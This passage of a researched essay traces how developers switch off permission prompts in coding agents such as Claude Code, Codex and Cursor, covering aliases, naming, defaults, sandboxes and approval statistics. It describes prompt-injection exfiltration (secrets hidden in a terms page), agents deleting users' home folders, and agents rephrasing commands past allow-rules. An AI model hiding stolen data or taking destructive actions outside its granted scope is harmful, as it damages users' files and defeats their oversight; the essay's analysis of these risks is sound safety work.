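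Another commenter reported that Claude, running without permission prompts, had written and run a script that deleted their home folder. One reader told them to stop trolling, and another had "major doubts". The story may be untrue, but if people who report accidents are met with disbelief, readers will hear mostly from those who have had none.

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, also commented in the thread. On 12 June he published recommendations for working with coding agents. He disabled all permission checks and had set up an alias, a shortcut for a longer command, called `claude-yolo`. He acknowledged that readers might call this irresponsible and said they could manage the risk by moving their work into Docker. But he added that the flag worked surprisingly well without Docker if they could watch the agent a little, treating Anthropic's condition as optional.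 Ronacher mentioned a video of Steinberger's workflow in the thread, so he knew how Steinberger worked, but this does not establish where he got the idea of using the flag.

Simon Willison linked to the recommendations the same day and praised their advice on programming languages and logging, but did not mention the flag. On 29 June he linked to a talk by Ronacher and put the flag first among the tips he passed on. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Coding*, relayed Ronacher's opinion that the flag "unlocks a huge amount of productivity". He wrote that he had not been "brave enough" to try it and planned to start inside a Docker container. Twelve years earlier, Hayden had teased people who switched SELinux off as cowards, whereas Willison seemed to feel that leaving the control on needed an excuse.

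Just over two days later, Willison (2025) described using the flag. A chatbot had written him a program to draw a fractal and a recipe for a container to run it in, but the program failed to compile. He started Claude Code with the flag in the folder holding these files on his Mac and told it to build the container. The fractal program ran in the container, but the agent editing the files and issuing the commands apparently ran directly on the Mac. The next day he said this experiment had taught him how much an AI model could achieve "in a sandbox", so readers could easily have assumed that he had kept to his plan.

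*How I use Claude Code (+ my best tips)* (Sewell, 2025) did not mention containers, a condition that Steinberger had knowingly ignored less than six weeks earlier. Steve Sewell, writing on the blog of the software company Builder.io on 11 July, used the flag in every session because he was tired of returning from a break to find the agent waiting for permission to edit a file. "It's not as dangerous as it sounds", he wrote, comparing it to the old yolo mode in Cursor, an AI code editor. He had never seen a destructive command in weeks of use. Sewell had also written a guide to Cursor that he said thousands of developers consulted every week, so part of his audience probably knew the habit already.

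### "Always" and "never"

Willison was openly enthusiastic by the end of September, and *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) has a section called "The joy of YOLO mode". He argued that permission prompts are tedious but, more importantly, make agents much worse at solving problems by trial and error. An agent can run a test, read the failure, change the code and try again dozens of times, but not if a person has to approve every attempt. This is a stronger reason to switch off a control than most SELinux users had. They wanted software to work as it should have in the first place, while the flag lets developers hand over a task and leave.

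Willison gave readers three options for using the flag. They could run it in a sandbox, run it on somebody else's computer, or take the risk. "Most people choose option 3", he wrote, without giving a source. He preferred a rented cloud machine. He learned only after publishing that Anthropic had instructions for using the flag in a container without internet access, and he added them as an update. If Willison had missed them, many people who picked up the flag from a list of tips probably had too.

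On 21 October, Willison gave a talk to Claude Code Anonymous, a San Francisco meetup for enthusiasts. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the slides. The audience cheered at the first slide, which introduced the reasons to always use the flag, but not at the next, which introduced the reasons never to use it.

Willison argued in favour of the flag, saying that Claude Code without permission prompts felt like "a completely different product". He suspected that many people who saw little value in coding agents had never used one that way. He had finished three side projects with the flag on in 48 hours. In one, the agent got a new text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further instructions from him, and he had breakfast while it worked.

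Willison's main argument against the flag was the risk of prompt injection. He argued that anyone who can get text into what the agent reads should be assumed to control what it does next. An attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private information, reads untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Restricting the agent's network access removes the third condition. He rejected using more AI to detect attacks because it does not work every time, and concluded that only a sandbox was credible. On his closing slide, he advised the audience to live dangerously, but in a sandbox.

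The two slides are therefore compatible, because Willison meant that people should use the flag, but only inside a sandbox. The audience cheered before he mentioned that condition, and the room was full of Claude Code enthusiasts, so the cheer is poor evidence of what developers in general think. But an injunctive norm depends on signs of approval, and people in the room could hear that the advice to use the flag was more popular than the condition.

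In the Hacker News thread *Living Dangerously with Claude*, a commenter pointed out a weakness in the sandbox advice. Injected instructions could make the agent hide a stolen password in the code it writes, and publishing that code would expose the password. Willison agreed and gave an example in which the agent encodes a machine's secrets and hides them in a website's terms and conditions page. Keeping passwords out of the sandbox would prevent this, but permission prompts would not, as another commenter noted.

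Willison also explained in the thread why his three projects had been safe. One ran in a container that he later deleted, and the initial research for another ran on a remote machine. For the third, he said the finished program runs inside a web browser's sandbox. That sandbox does not restrict the agent, which according to the talk did part of the work on his laptop.

At the end of December, Willison wrote in *2025*, his review of the year, that he ran in YOLO mode "all the time" despite knowing the risks. He added that it hadn't harmed him yet, "and that's the problem". Of the people in this account who reported no harm, he was the only one who treated that as a warning. He did not say how often he used the mode on his own computer, and he was using Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code almost daily.

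### Aliases and lost names

Claude Code shows a warning when someone first uses `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Composio's *Claude Code’s --dangerously-skip-permissions* explains that the tool then saves the user's acceptance, so the warning normally appears only once. After that, typing the flag at the start of a session is still a small reminder of what it does, but a developer who uses an alias sees neither the warning nor the word "dangerously".

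Aliases are also easy to pass on, because each is a single line in a settings file. *The Power of Letting Go*, a blog post by a developer who runs Claude with the flag by default, presents the alias `yolo` with the note "Credit to Pete for this alias," then includes the alias in a workflow for readers to copy. The post doesn't identify Pete, who could be Peter Steinberger or a colleague.

The post admits that giving an AI full access to a computer is reckless, but reassures readers that the agent works only in project folders and still needs confirmation for critical operations, such as deleting a database. The flag guarantees neither restriction. A cautious agent may well ask before deleting a database, but with the flag on, a confused or manipulated one could delete it without asking.

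Understanding Data's *YOLO Mode Configuration* recommends an alias similar to Ronacher's, with the same name, `claude-yolo`, and promises uninterrupted "flow state". The shared name is weak evidence of copying, because two people could easily have come up with it independently. Cursor users already spoke of yolo mode, and a commenter on Steinberger's post had used the word for Claude before Ronacher published his recommendations.

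By March 2026, the alias on Builder.io's blog no longer included a joke about danger. Gopinath (2026), in *50 Claude Code Tips and Best Practices For Daily Use*, made the alias `cc` the first tip. Gopinath says the flag's name is intentionally scary and that people should use the flag only once they fully understand what Claude Code can do to their work. A later tip, on controlling the agent from a phone, recommends the alias again because the agent won't stop for approval. Allow-rules first appear in tip 33 and sandboxes in tip 34.

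InfoQ (2026) had already reported in January that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, almost never uses the flag. He allows common commands that he knows are safe on his machine, such as those that build and test his project, and uses the flag only for long tasks inside a sandbox. Readers of the article might not realize this, because it lists Cherny among its sources, includes several of his habits, and gives the flag as the first of its 50 tips.

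An alias lasts until somebody deletes it, whereas a restart undoes `setenforce 0`. It also applies to every project on the machine, including later ones that hold production passwords. Users can get so used to the flag that they forget its name. Paul Jungwirth, a programmer who had long since enabled it globally, wrote in Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026), in these or very similar words, that he always ran with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` "(or whatever it's called)".

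### Tutorials for people who cannot read the prompts

DavidAI311's tutorial *--dangerously-skip-permissions* says the option "might be the single most important flag you'll ever learn". The tutorial is for "vibe coders", people who build software by instructing an AI and may never have written any code. It argues that they cannot judge whether a command is dangerous, so they press "yes" every time and the permission prompts only slow them down.

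The argument is sound but incomplete. Working without the prompts is also riskier for the same people, because they may not recognise damage or know how to repair it. To address this, the tutorial recommends saving versions of the project with Git, a tool that records changes, and starting the agent only in a project folder. It mentions containers as the most secure method but calls them "overkill for most vibe coders".

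A command can reach any file the user can, so the tutorial is also wrong to claim that starting in a project folder limits the agent to that folder. In a case that Willison (2025) quoted that December, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three folders and, by mistake, the home directory. Git could not have restored files it had never recorded. DavidAI311 reported using Claude for more than 12 hours a day, for months, without a wrong deletion. In the only visible reply, David Duymelinck called allowing everything "a bad way of working" and told readers to learn the permission settings instead.

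Another article, *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, alters remarks from Willison's October talk in a passage on when YOLO mode makes sense. It repeats his comment that the mode feels like a completely different product, and says that people who dismiss coding agents have never experienced it "in all its glory". Willison had been speaking of people who "don't appreciate the value" of coding agents. The article introduces him as the person who coined the term "prompt injection" and understands the risks better than almost anyone, which makes his enthusiasm more persuasive.

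The article also reports that Anthropic's engineers used the flag when they had a group of agents build a C compiler, and it includes their note about running it in a container.

### What people thought everyone did

Willison's "most people" was one of several guesses about how others behaved. A commenter on his talk wrote that anyone who came from Cursor already worked without prompts by default. Jungwirth, explaining in June 2026 why he always used the flag, wrote "I assume everyone does." None of them gave a count. Anthropic's figure of a quarter of interactive sessions is far from everyone, though it is for sessions rather than people. *Maximum PC*'s editor had made a similar mistake about User Account Control.

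Jungwirth was much more careful than that sentence suggests. His account held cloud credentials, login keys and password files from dozens of customers, so he gave Claude a separate account on the computer without any of them, and its own test databases. Claude could not upload code without him, because he kept the password for its key, and it had to ask him to run anything that needed administrator rights. He still worried that the agent might exploit a flaw in Linux to gain more access, and had begun installing updates by hand more often.

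He introduced this arrangement as "unusual". In his view, then, only the isolation set him apart, since everyone ran the agent without prompts. A reader who copied just the supposedly normal part would be running without prompts and without the isolation that made doing so reasonable.

Others used the same arrangement. joshtronic (2026) moved agents to a separate account with mostly read-only access and found that YOLO mode "doesn't feel nearly as scary". *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a newsletter post, describes an account for Claude that can change only its own files and shared ones. A separate account is a weaker barrier than the containers or virtual machines Anthropic had asked for. But the advice did not simply become more careless over time, because these writers had brought back the idea that the flag needs a barrier.

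How many people followed this advice is unknown. The discussion of Willison's talk had 250 points, but people sometimes upvote links because they want to argue with them. Developers tired of permission prompts can also find the flag in Anthropic's documentation without reading a blog post. Only Anthropic could compare how often people used the flag before and after a popular post, and even a jump would be hard to attribute to any one post, because several appeared in the same month and the product was growing quickly.

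### "The only safe mode"

In May 2026, Jim Fisher, an engineer at Granola, which makes an AI notetaking app, reversed the usual advice in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, writing that he was more nervous about engineers who did not use the flag than about those who did. In another version of the post, he told people who kept the default that their setup was "probably unsafe". Ronacher, by contrast, had expected readers to call him irresponsible for using the flag.

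Fisher's argument begins with an agent that writes a script, runs it, finds a bug, edits the script and asks to run it again. The user reads the first few requests, but checking them soon feels like work and the last ten were fine, so the user starts approving without reading. Fisher concludes that this person is already skipping permissions, but still has to sit at the keyboard to approve each request.

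Fisher adds that companies don't have someone approve every script an employee runs. They give the employee an account, and each service limits what that account can do, so the limits hold without anyone having to stay alert. He argues that an agent should likewise have its own limited credentials. He then compares Bob, who keeps the prompts on, with his colleague Alice, who uses the flag. Bob worries him more, because Bob's reluctance to use the flag suggests that his machine holds credentials he doesn't trust the agent with, and one day he will approve the wrong command.

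Fisher is largely right about the prompts. Even Alpert (2025), who was "unnerved" to see others run agents without restrictions, admitted in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that she usually approved whatever command an agent asked about. Fisher is also right that credentials matter more than prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts ten damaging actions a year on a laptop with full access. A tired user who stops 5% of them, the rate late in a session in Anthropic's test, lets 9.5 through. With the flag, all ten get through. If limited credentials make nine of the ten attempts fail, about one gets through with or without prompts.

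But in this example the flag never makes anyone safer. Alice is safer than Bob only if she has limited the agent's credentials and he has not, and Bob could limit them too and still keep his prompts. Fisher answers that the flag "forces" people to set up proper permissions, but nothing in the software requires them to. Steinberger and Sewell used the flag for weeks on ordinary computers. joshtronic isolated the agents first and gave them more freedom afterwards, the reverse of the order Fisher's argument needs.

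A commenter on Willison's talk who used approval prompts still saw the value of limiting the agent's credentials, a step Fisher thinks Bob won't take. The commenter had deliberately kept approvals on while Claude Code ran about 40 commands in 15 minutes and found a fault in their Amazon cloud account. Afterwards, they began creating a restricted account for the agent to use next time.

Fisher's comparison with employees also leaves out the laptop. The services he describes check who is asking before they give access to company data, but no such service protects a home directory. A separate user account like Jungwirth's would protect it. Fisher's post is best read as an argument for limiting what an agent can reach, though its headline recommends something else.

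### A "bad standard", and the case for allow-rules

A careful argument against the habit appeared in January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. *--dangerously-skip-permissions* notes that some people focused on AI safety let coding agents run "completely unrestricted", and calls this "a bad standard to have", though it says that someone running agents this way at the time would probably be fine.

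The post mainly warns that people will keep their habits while agents change. Someone who accepts today's risk may never reconsider it, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. The post therefore recommends that users decide in advance what they are willing to lose. It also advises against weighing benefits against risks case by case, because the benefits are concrete and the risks are invisible until something goes wrong. It argues that users should instead set hard limits on the damage an agent can do and be as productive as possible within them.

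The post then argues that today's settings matter because less capable agents can still steal information or run malicious code. This is its response to people who think that only a future superhuman AI matters. By analogy, it says people should remove asbestos from their roofs even when a nuclear power threatens their country.

Better models may also make fewer mistakes, which could reduce the danger. But personal experience would then be an even worse guide, because more developers would have a clean record. They would trust their agents with more, and a rare accident could then do more harm. In the Hacker News thread *Running Claude Code dangerously (safely)*, which emilburzo posted in 2026, a commenter who had used the flag for at least four months and had "yet to be bitten" judged it "mostly fine". Even if that record is accurate, it may be a poor guide to the next model or a larger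 task.

The LessWrong post gives no figures for how many safety researchers use the flag, and its author declined to recommend specific protections for lack of expertise. One reader used the flag inside a container. Another distrusted even virtual machines, because agents were becoming good at finding flaws in them, and wanted a system that held nothing its owner cared about. A third received about 100 permission requests an hour and approved them without looking closely. The post demands hard limits, but using the flag within those limits is compatible with that demand, so its position is closer to Fisher's than their titles suggest. The two disagree about the message a prominent user sends by recommending the flag.

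Some critics wanted to keep the prompts but reduce their number. In the discussion of Willison's talk, a commenter named jampa didn't understand the enthusiasm for the flag, since allow-rules took so little time to set up. The commenter wrote that without prompts, Claude would have dropped a test database or deleted unsaved work the previous week. To jampa, the worst offenders were popular projects whose instructions told people to use YOLO mode without mentioning the risks. Such instructions resemble the tutorials that told readers to disable SELinux before anything had failed.

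Another commenter had tried allow-rules and given up. An agent allowed to run the tests with one command will phrase the next request differently, perhaps as `python3 -m pytest` or `bash -c pytest`, and each version needs a new rule. The commenter called it "a never ending game of whitelisting". Someone suggested pattern-matching rules, but a pattern loose enough to cover every variation may permit far more than tests. A Cursor user said its agent had asked to run `bash -c "npm test"` and offered to allow `bash` in future, which would let it run practically anything.

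Allow-rules therefore suit work like Cherny's, where the agent consistently uses a project's few stable commands. They are a poor fit for open-ended tasks such as tracking down a fault on an unfamiliar machine, because neither the user nor the agent knows in advance which commands the task will need. Willison's favourite examples were open-ended tasks, and he ran at least one in a container that he discarded afterwards.

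## Names and defaults in other coding agents

Most of Claude Code's rivals also have a setting that turns off permission prompts. Its name is a warning in some agents and a joke or an expression of trust in others, while OpenAI's version has both a warning and a joke as names. The agents also have different defaults, so a developer who never changes the setting may see many prompts in one agent and almost none in another.

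### From "Yolo Mode" to "Run Everything"

Cursor (2024) first used a joking name, "Yolo Mode", when it announced on 17 December 2024 that its agent could run terminal commands by itself. Cursor's *0.46.x · Changelog* extended the mode to MCP tools, which connect an agent to outside services such as databases. A screenshot in Cursor's *0.48.x · Changelog* shows Yolo in the same menu as Ask, Plan and Teach, as if it were one more way of working.

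Cursor dropped the name within six months. On 8 June 2025, deanrie (2025), in *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, told a user that the setting was now "auto-run mode" and had moved to the Chat tab. Cursor 1.3, released that July, also replaced auto-run's denylists with allowlists, according to Venom, in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. A denylist lets a harmful command run automatically if nobody thought to list it, whereas an allowlist lets only listed commands run automatically.

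Cursor added Auto-review, its form of automated review, in version 3.6, which VibecodedThis' *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review* dates to 29 May 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *CLI Changelog* (2026) shows that Cursor's command-line version got the mode on 22 June, as a middle ground between Allowlist and "Run Everything". "Run Everything" is a plainer name for the old Yolo mode.

Users kept using the term "yolo mode" after the renaming. Steve Sewell was still comparing Claude Code's flag to Cursor's yolo mode a month later. In May 2026, a post on Google's developer forum, *Help*, explained how to get "YOLO mode or similar" in Antigravity CLI, where the setting is under `/permissions`.

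Google had used the word in an earlier agent, Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's *Core concepts* lists YOLO as an approval mode and sums it up as "High risk, high speed." Users in this mode need not review the agent's actions. *Core concepts* expands the abbreviation as "You Only Look Once", which is also the name of a family of image-recognition models. Documentation hosted by Mintlify marks the short option `--yolo` as deprecated in favor of `--approval-mode yolo`.

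OpenAI's *feat*, the code change that introduced Codex's bypass flag, named it `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. The help text read "EXTREMELY DANGEROUS. Intended solely for running in environments that are externally sandboxed." But by October 2025, OpenAI's *README / docs refactor (#2724)* (2025) labelled the setting "YOLO (not recommended)" and gave `--yolo` as an alias. OpenAI's current documentation has returned to a sterner label, "Dangerous full access", but *Command line options* still lists the alias, so developers can type six characters instead of 42 to get the same result. Claude Code's users had to create their own shortcut.

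GitHub Copilot CLI adopted the "yolo" name later. The help text that Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) saved on 26 September 2025 includes `--allow-all-tools` but not the broader `--allow-all`. According to GitHub, `--allow-all` lets the agent use every tool, file path and web address without asking, and `--yolo` does the same. GitHub's *Command-line commands* also lists `/yolo`, which turns on all these permissions during a session. Release notes of 26 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), still mention `--yolo`.

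GitHub strongly recommends using these options only in an isolated environment. It also tells users never to set up an alias that applies them every time the tool starts, though Armin Ronacher and Builder.io's list of tips had recommended that kind of alias for Claude Code.

In Amazon's agent, Kiro, the setting is called `trust-all-tools`. The name emphasizes the tools, but one of them is the command line, which runs whatever it receives, so the user has to trust the agent's choice of commands, including any choice influenced by text an attacker has planted. When Amazon introduced automated review in Kiro on 10 November 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) called the older setting "risky for production workloads". Amazon still kept that setting and left the new review off by default.

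Settings known as "YOLO" can remove different amounts of protection in different agents. Claude Code's flag leaves a sandbox in place if the user has set one up, whereas Codex's `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the prompts. According to Tenten, Kimi Code's `--yolo` approves actions but still lets the agent ask the user questions, while a separate option, `--afk`, dismisses those questions too. A developer who is used to Claude Code's flag and uses `--yolo` in Codex may give up a sandbox without realising it.

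Vendors' guides blur these differences. Jia and Sekaran's September 2026 post for the container company Docker, *What is YOLO Mode?*, lists Codex's `--full-auto` among versions of "the same switch". According to OpenAI's documentation, `--full-auto` keeps the sandbox and still allows approval requests, so it is much closer to Codex's ordinary mode than to YOLO mode.

### Whether a frightening name deters anyone

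The word "dangerously" has a well-known precedent in React, a library for building web pages that Facebook released in 2013. React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` inserts raw HTML into a page. If an attacker wrote part of that HTML, visitors' browsers may run the attacker's code. Claude Code's terminal interface uses React, so its developers would have known the name, although this doesn't prove they borrowed it.

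React code usually goes into a shared project, where a colleague can also notice the word during review or search for it later. A developer types a coding agent's bypass flag in a private terminal, and nobody else sees it unless it ends up in a shared script. Any deterrent effect of the flag's name must therefore be mostly on the person who already wants to use it.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether a frightening name reduces use. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start without permission prompts. In a one-week sample, 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with `trust-all-tools` on. Claude Code's option has the more frightening name but the higher rate of use. However, the two products have different users and defaults, and Claude Code's users had seen far more public advice to turn the prompts off. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect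 of the name, and shows only that a frightening name is not enough to make the practice rare.

Developers do notice the word, as Willison's and Sewell's remarks about the flag showed, but both still used the flag. Jungwirth eventually forgot the flag's exact name, as the habituation research would predict for a warning that never changes, though three bloggers are too few to generalize from.

A playful name could encourage people to turn on a risky setting, not just fail to deter them. "YOLO" is a joke about being reckless, so people can recommend the setting in public without claiming that it is safe. That may weaken the disapproval that an injunctive norm depends on. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning new users different names for the same setting and counting how many turn it on under each name. Cursor's renaming might have allowed a rough before-and-after comparison, but the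 setting also moved to a different tab, and other features were changing at the same time.

### The same commands in different agents

Defaults affect even developers who have never read a tip about bypass flags. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems as of July 2026. It describes the defaults of OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, as the inverse of Codex's. OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder, but it asks for approval before touching files elsewhere, before reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords, and when the agent seems stuck in a loop.

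Codex starts with a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode in which the agent can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands inside those limits, but needs approval for anything beyond them. Network access is off by default, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026).

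Neither OpenCode nor Codex asks the user for approval before running `npm test` to check its work. OpenCode runs the tests with all the user's permissions, so malicious code hidden in them can read the login keys in the user's home folder and send them to an attacker. In Codex, the same code may be able to read the keys but can't connect to the internet to send them.

Next, the agent tries to run `npm install`, which downloads the packages the project depends on and may run scripts they contain. OpenCode again runs the command without asking for approval, because it checks the command's text for paths outside the project and finds none. Codex stops for approval because the command needs network access. If the user approves and the command runs outside the sandbox, a malicious package can do as much damage as it could in OpenCode, so protection depends on the user noticing the danger before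 approving.

Other agents would treat the two commands differently:

| Agent and mode | `npm test` | `npm install` | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, default | Runs | Runs | None |
| Pi, default | Runs | Runs | None built in |
| Codex, default | Runs in the sandbox | Asks | On |
| Gemini CLI, default | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks | Asks | Optional |
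| Kiro, no saved rules | Asks | Asks | Optional |

The table applies to users who have no allow-rules and have not turned on a sandbox or automated review. But current versions of Claude Code normally start in auto mode, and Cursor also starts with automated review. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor runs allowlisted commands immediately, sandboxes others where it can, and sends the rest to the reviewer.

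Counting the people who use a bypass flag misses some of the unprotected work. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, has no general permission prompts to bypass, and its tools run with the user's full rights. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". An OpenCode or Pi user who has never changed a setting can have less protection than a Codex user who has turned off every prompt with `--ask-for-approval never`, because that option leaves the sandbox on.

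Codex's default also shows how a sandbox can replace prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. OpenAI found that even these interruptions frustrated people enough that they switched to full access, which also removes the sandbox. Many of the blocked actions were ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts. SELinux's first policy in Fedora similarly blocked routine work, which gave people a reason to turn SELinux off entirely.

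OpenCode shows few permission prompts, and it is designed to keep them from creating overly broad allow-rules. It uses a list of about 130 command patterns to decide how much of a command to remember, so permanently approving one commit would allow `git commit` but not every command that begins with `git`. Barbaste and colleagues also found a second version of the permission system, running in parallel, that denies actions by default, so OpenCode's current default could be reversed.

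The study shows what the code permits but doesn't measure how many people keep the default settings. For Claude Code, the researchers used a copy of the source code that was circulating publicly, and they corrected several errors from their April edition.

### Limits on the switch

Even with its bypass flag on, Claude Code asks for approval in some cases besides the deletion of critical directories. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it still prompts when a user has written an ask rule, which requires approval for a particular tool, or when a command would read files outside the project and the user has chosen to block such reads. A developer could use the flag for routine work and keep prompts for publishing code. The protection against dangerous deletions is less firm, because users can turn that prompt off as well.

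Claude Code has also refused to start with the flag under root, the Linux and macOS account with unlimited rights, unless it detects a sandbox. This protects the operating system from the agent, but not the user's documents and keys, which an ordinary account can already reach. Containers often run programs as root, so without the sandbox exception the rule would obstruct using the flag in containers, as Anthropic recommends.

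Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, blocks twelve command patterns even with `--yolo`, covering actions such as erasing the whole disk or shutting the machine down. It reads its YOLO setting only at startup, so that instructions planted in something it loads later can't switch the mode on. A blocklist like this takes little effort and rarely gets in the way, but it doesn't stop a command that deletes only the project or uploads a password.

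Gemini CLI users can't save yolo as the default in the settings file and must request it at every launch, according to codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*. An alias that includes the option would get around this, as it does for Claude Code's warning.

Some coding agents let companies block YOLO mode. Gemini CLI has an administrator setting for this called `security.disableYoloMode`. Tabnine's command-line agent, which also uses the name YOLO, allows the mode unless an administrator blocks it. For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a file where administrators list the permitted approval and sandbox settings, which users can't override. If a developer then starts Codex with `--yolo`, Codex falls back to a permitted setting and notifies the developer.

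When Codex downloads the requirements from OpenAI's servers, it runs without them if the download fails and there is no valid saved copy. Installing a requirements file on the machine removes the need for the download. Neither method restricts other agents, so an employee who can't use YOLO mode in Codex may still be able to install Pi. Freelancers are their own administrators, so they can reverse any such setting they make.

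According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), by 23 June 2026 Cursor's documentation warned administrators and users that its ordinary controls (allowlists and the reviewing model) were best-effort guardrails and not hard security boundaries.

### What spread between products

Jia and Sekaran say YOLO mode appeared in Cursor before Claude Code, and Cursor's changelog supports an early date. The word later appeared in Gemini CLI, Codex, Copilot CLI, Kimi Code and Hermes. Vendors may have copied one another or used a word their customers already knew. The evidence for copying is stronger for Tabnine, whose `--approval-mode=yolo` has the same option name and value as Gemini CLI's.

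By July 2026, Mistral had renamed the `auto_approve` setting in its agent, Vibe, to `bypass_tool_permissions`, which makes it clearer that the user is giving up a safeguard. But Vibe still classifies its most permissive profile as "YOLO".

Barbaste and colleagues found firmer evidence of copying in other controls. Codex copied, almost word for word, Claude Code's names for the points where a company's own script can inspect or block an action. Hermes offers optional automated review of risky commands, and its developers credit Codex in the code for the idea. Both borrowings can make an agent safer, so imitation between vendors has spread safety controls as well as ways to switch them off.

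Sandboxes have spread less evenly. Codex and Gemini CLI both built them for Linux, macOS and Windows, but Gemini CLI leaves its sandbox off by default. Claude Code's sandbox is also optional, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. Hermes and OpenCode, both large projects, have chosen not to build one, although Hermes can run commands inside a container. A vendor can add a `--yolo` alias in a line or two, but a sandbox of this kind takes thousands of lines of code and separate work for each operating system.

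## How many developers remove approval prompts, and why

Two vendors have published figures on how often their users work without permission prompts. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code date from August 2026, and Giri and Raina's for Amazon's Kiro from November. The figures range from about an eighth to more than half, largely because they measure different things.

| What the vendor counted | Share |
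|---|---|
| Kiro command-line sessions that started with `trust-all-tools` on | 13.4% |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that start with a bypass flag | 25% |
| Active command-line users of Claude Code with a hand-made allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Claude Code users who have ever used a bypass flag or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |

The 62% includes people who tried the flag once, or who stopped the prompts for a single harmless command such as `ls`, which lists files. The 25% comes closer to measuring habit, but like Microsoft's figure for User Account Control, it counts sessions, not people. Anthropic doesn't say where those sessions ran, and some were probably in containers, where it recommends the flag. It is therefore unknown how many developers routinely run an agent without prompts on an ordinary computer.

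All four figures cover only people who use coding agents. In Stack Overflow's surveys, which Wu and colleagues cite, 31% of developers used them in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

Experienced users remove approval prompts more often than new users do. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which drew on millions of Claude Code sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder calls the increase small. Some may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work when an agent is rewriting the wrong file, but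 a deletion or an upload may finish before anyone can stop it.

Vaughan's and Herley's explanations both predict this rise. A person who has had 750 uneventful sessions may fear accidents less, and a person who uses the agent all day saves more time by removing the prompts. The rise could also appear without anyone changing their habits, if people who put up with the prompts tend to give up on Claude Code early. The 750-session group would then contain a larger share of people who ran without prompts from the start.

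### What a 97% approval rate can show

People who do see permission prompts nearly always approve them. Claude Code's users approve 97%, according to Anthropic. Kiro showed prompts before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command), and its users approved 97.1% of those prompts. That works out to 158 prompts and four or five refusals per 1,000 tool calls.

As with User Account Control, the approval rate alone can't show whether users approve requests "reflexively", though Anthropic takes its figure as a sign that many do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but lets about 29 of the harmful ones through.

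More generally, let h be the share of requests that deserve refusal, d the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then:

refusal rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

The vendors' records show only that users refused about 3% of requests, not how many requests deserved refusal. If 10% did, users caught at most about 30% of them. If only 0.5% did, users may have caught every one, and most of the requests they refused would have been harmless.

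Amazon's internal trial of automated review gives a rough idea of how many approval requests are routine. Over one week, the reviewing model allowed about 97% of actions, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The model can be wrong, and it reviewed only actions that no saved rule covered. Still, if most requests are as routine as this suggests, attentive people would also approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. Experiments that plant a known danger provide better evidence. In Anthropic's test, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved the planted danger.

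Anthropic had reported a lower approval rate, 93%, in March 2026. Users may have become less careful by August, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands they didn't want. Anthropic also introduced auto mode in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group. Saved allow-rules should have lowered the rate, because they mostly remove requests that people would have approved.

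Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, and Anthropic contrasts this with the 3% of permission requests they refuse. People may well read plans more closely, but the contrast is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad decision is enough reason to reject it. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions, each with a 3% chance of being unacceptable, careful users would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39).

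People who refuse few commands may still supervise the agent in other ways. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code or corrected its work after 50.2% of their instructions. The rate was similar among people who left all the coding to it. Most of these interventions were corrections made after the agent had finished, which can repair bad code but can't undo a password leak.

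Developers also say they step in mainly over the quality of the agent's work. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### How "don't ask again" builds broad rules

An agent might ask to read a page of documentation with `curl https://docs.example.com/install` and, after the user approves, ask again for the next page. A rule allowing only the exact address would prevent prompts only for repeats of that request, so a useful rule has to cover similar requests too. The security company UpGuard (2026) explains that Claude Code may therefore offer to allow a command with any arguments, which for curl is the rule `Bash(curl:*)`.

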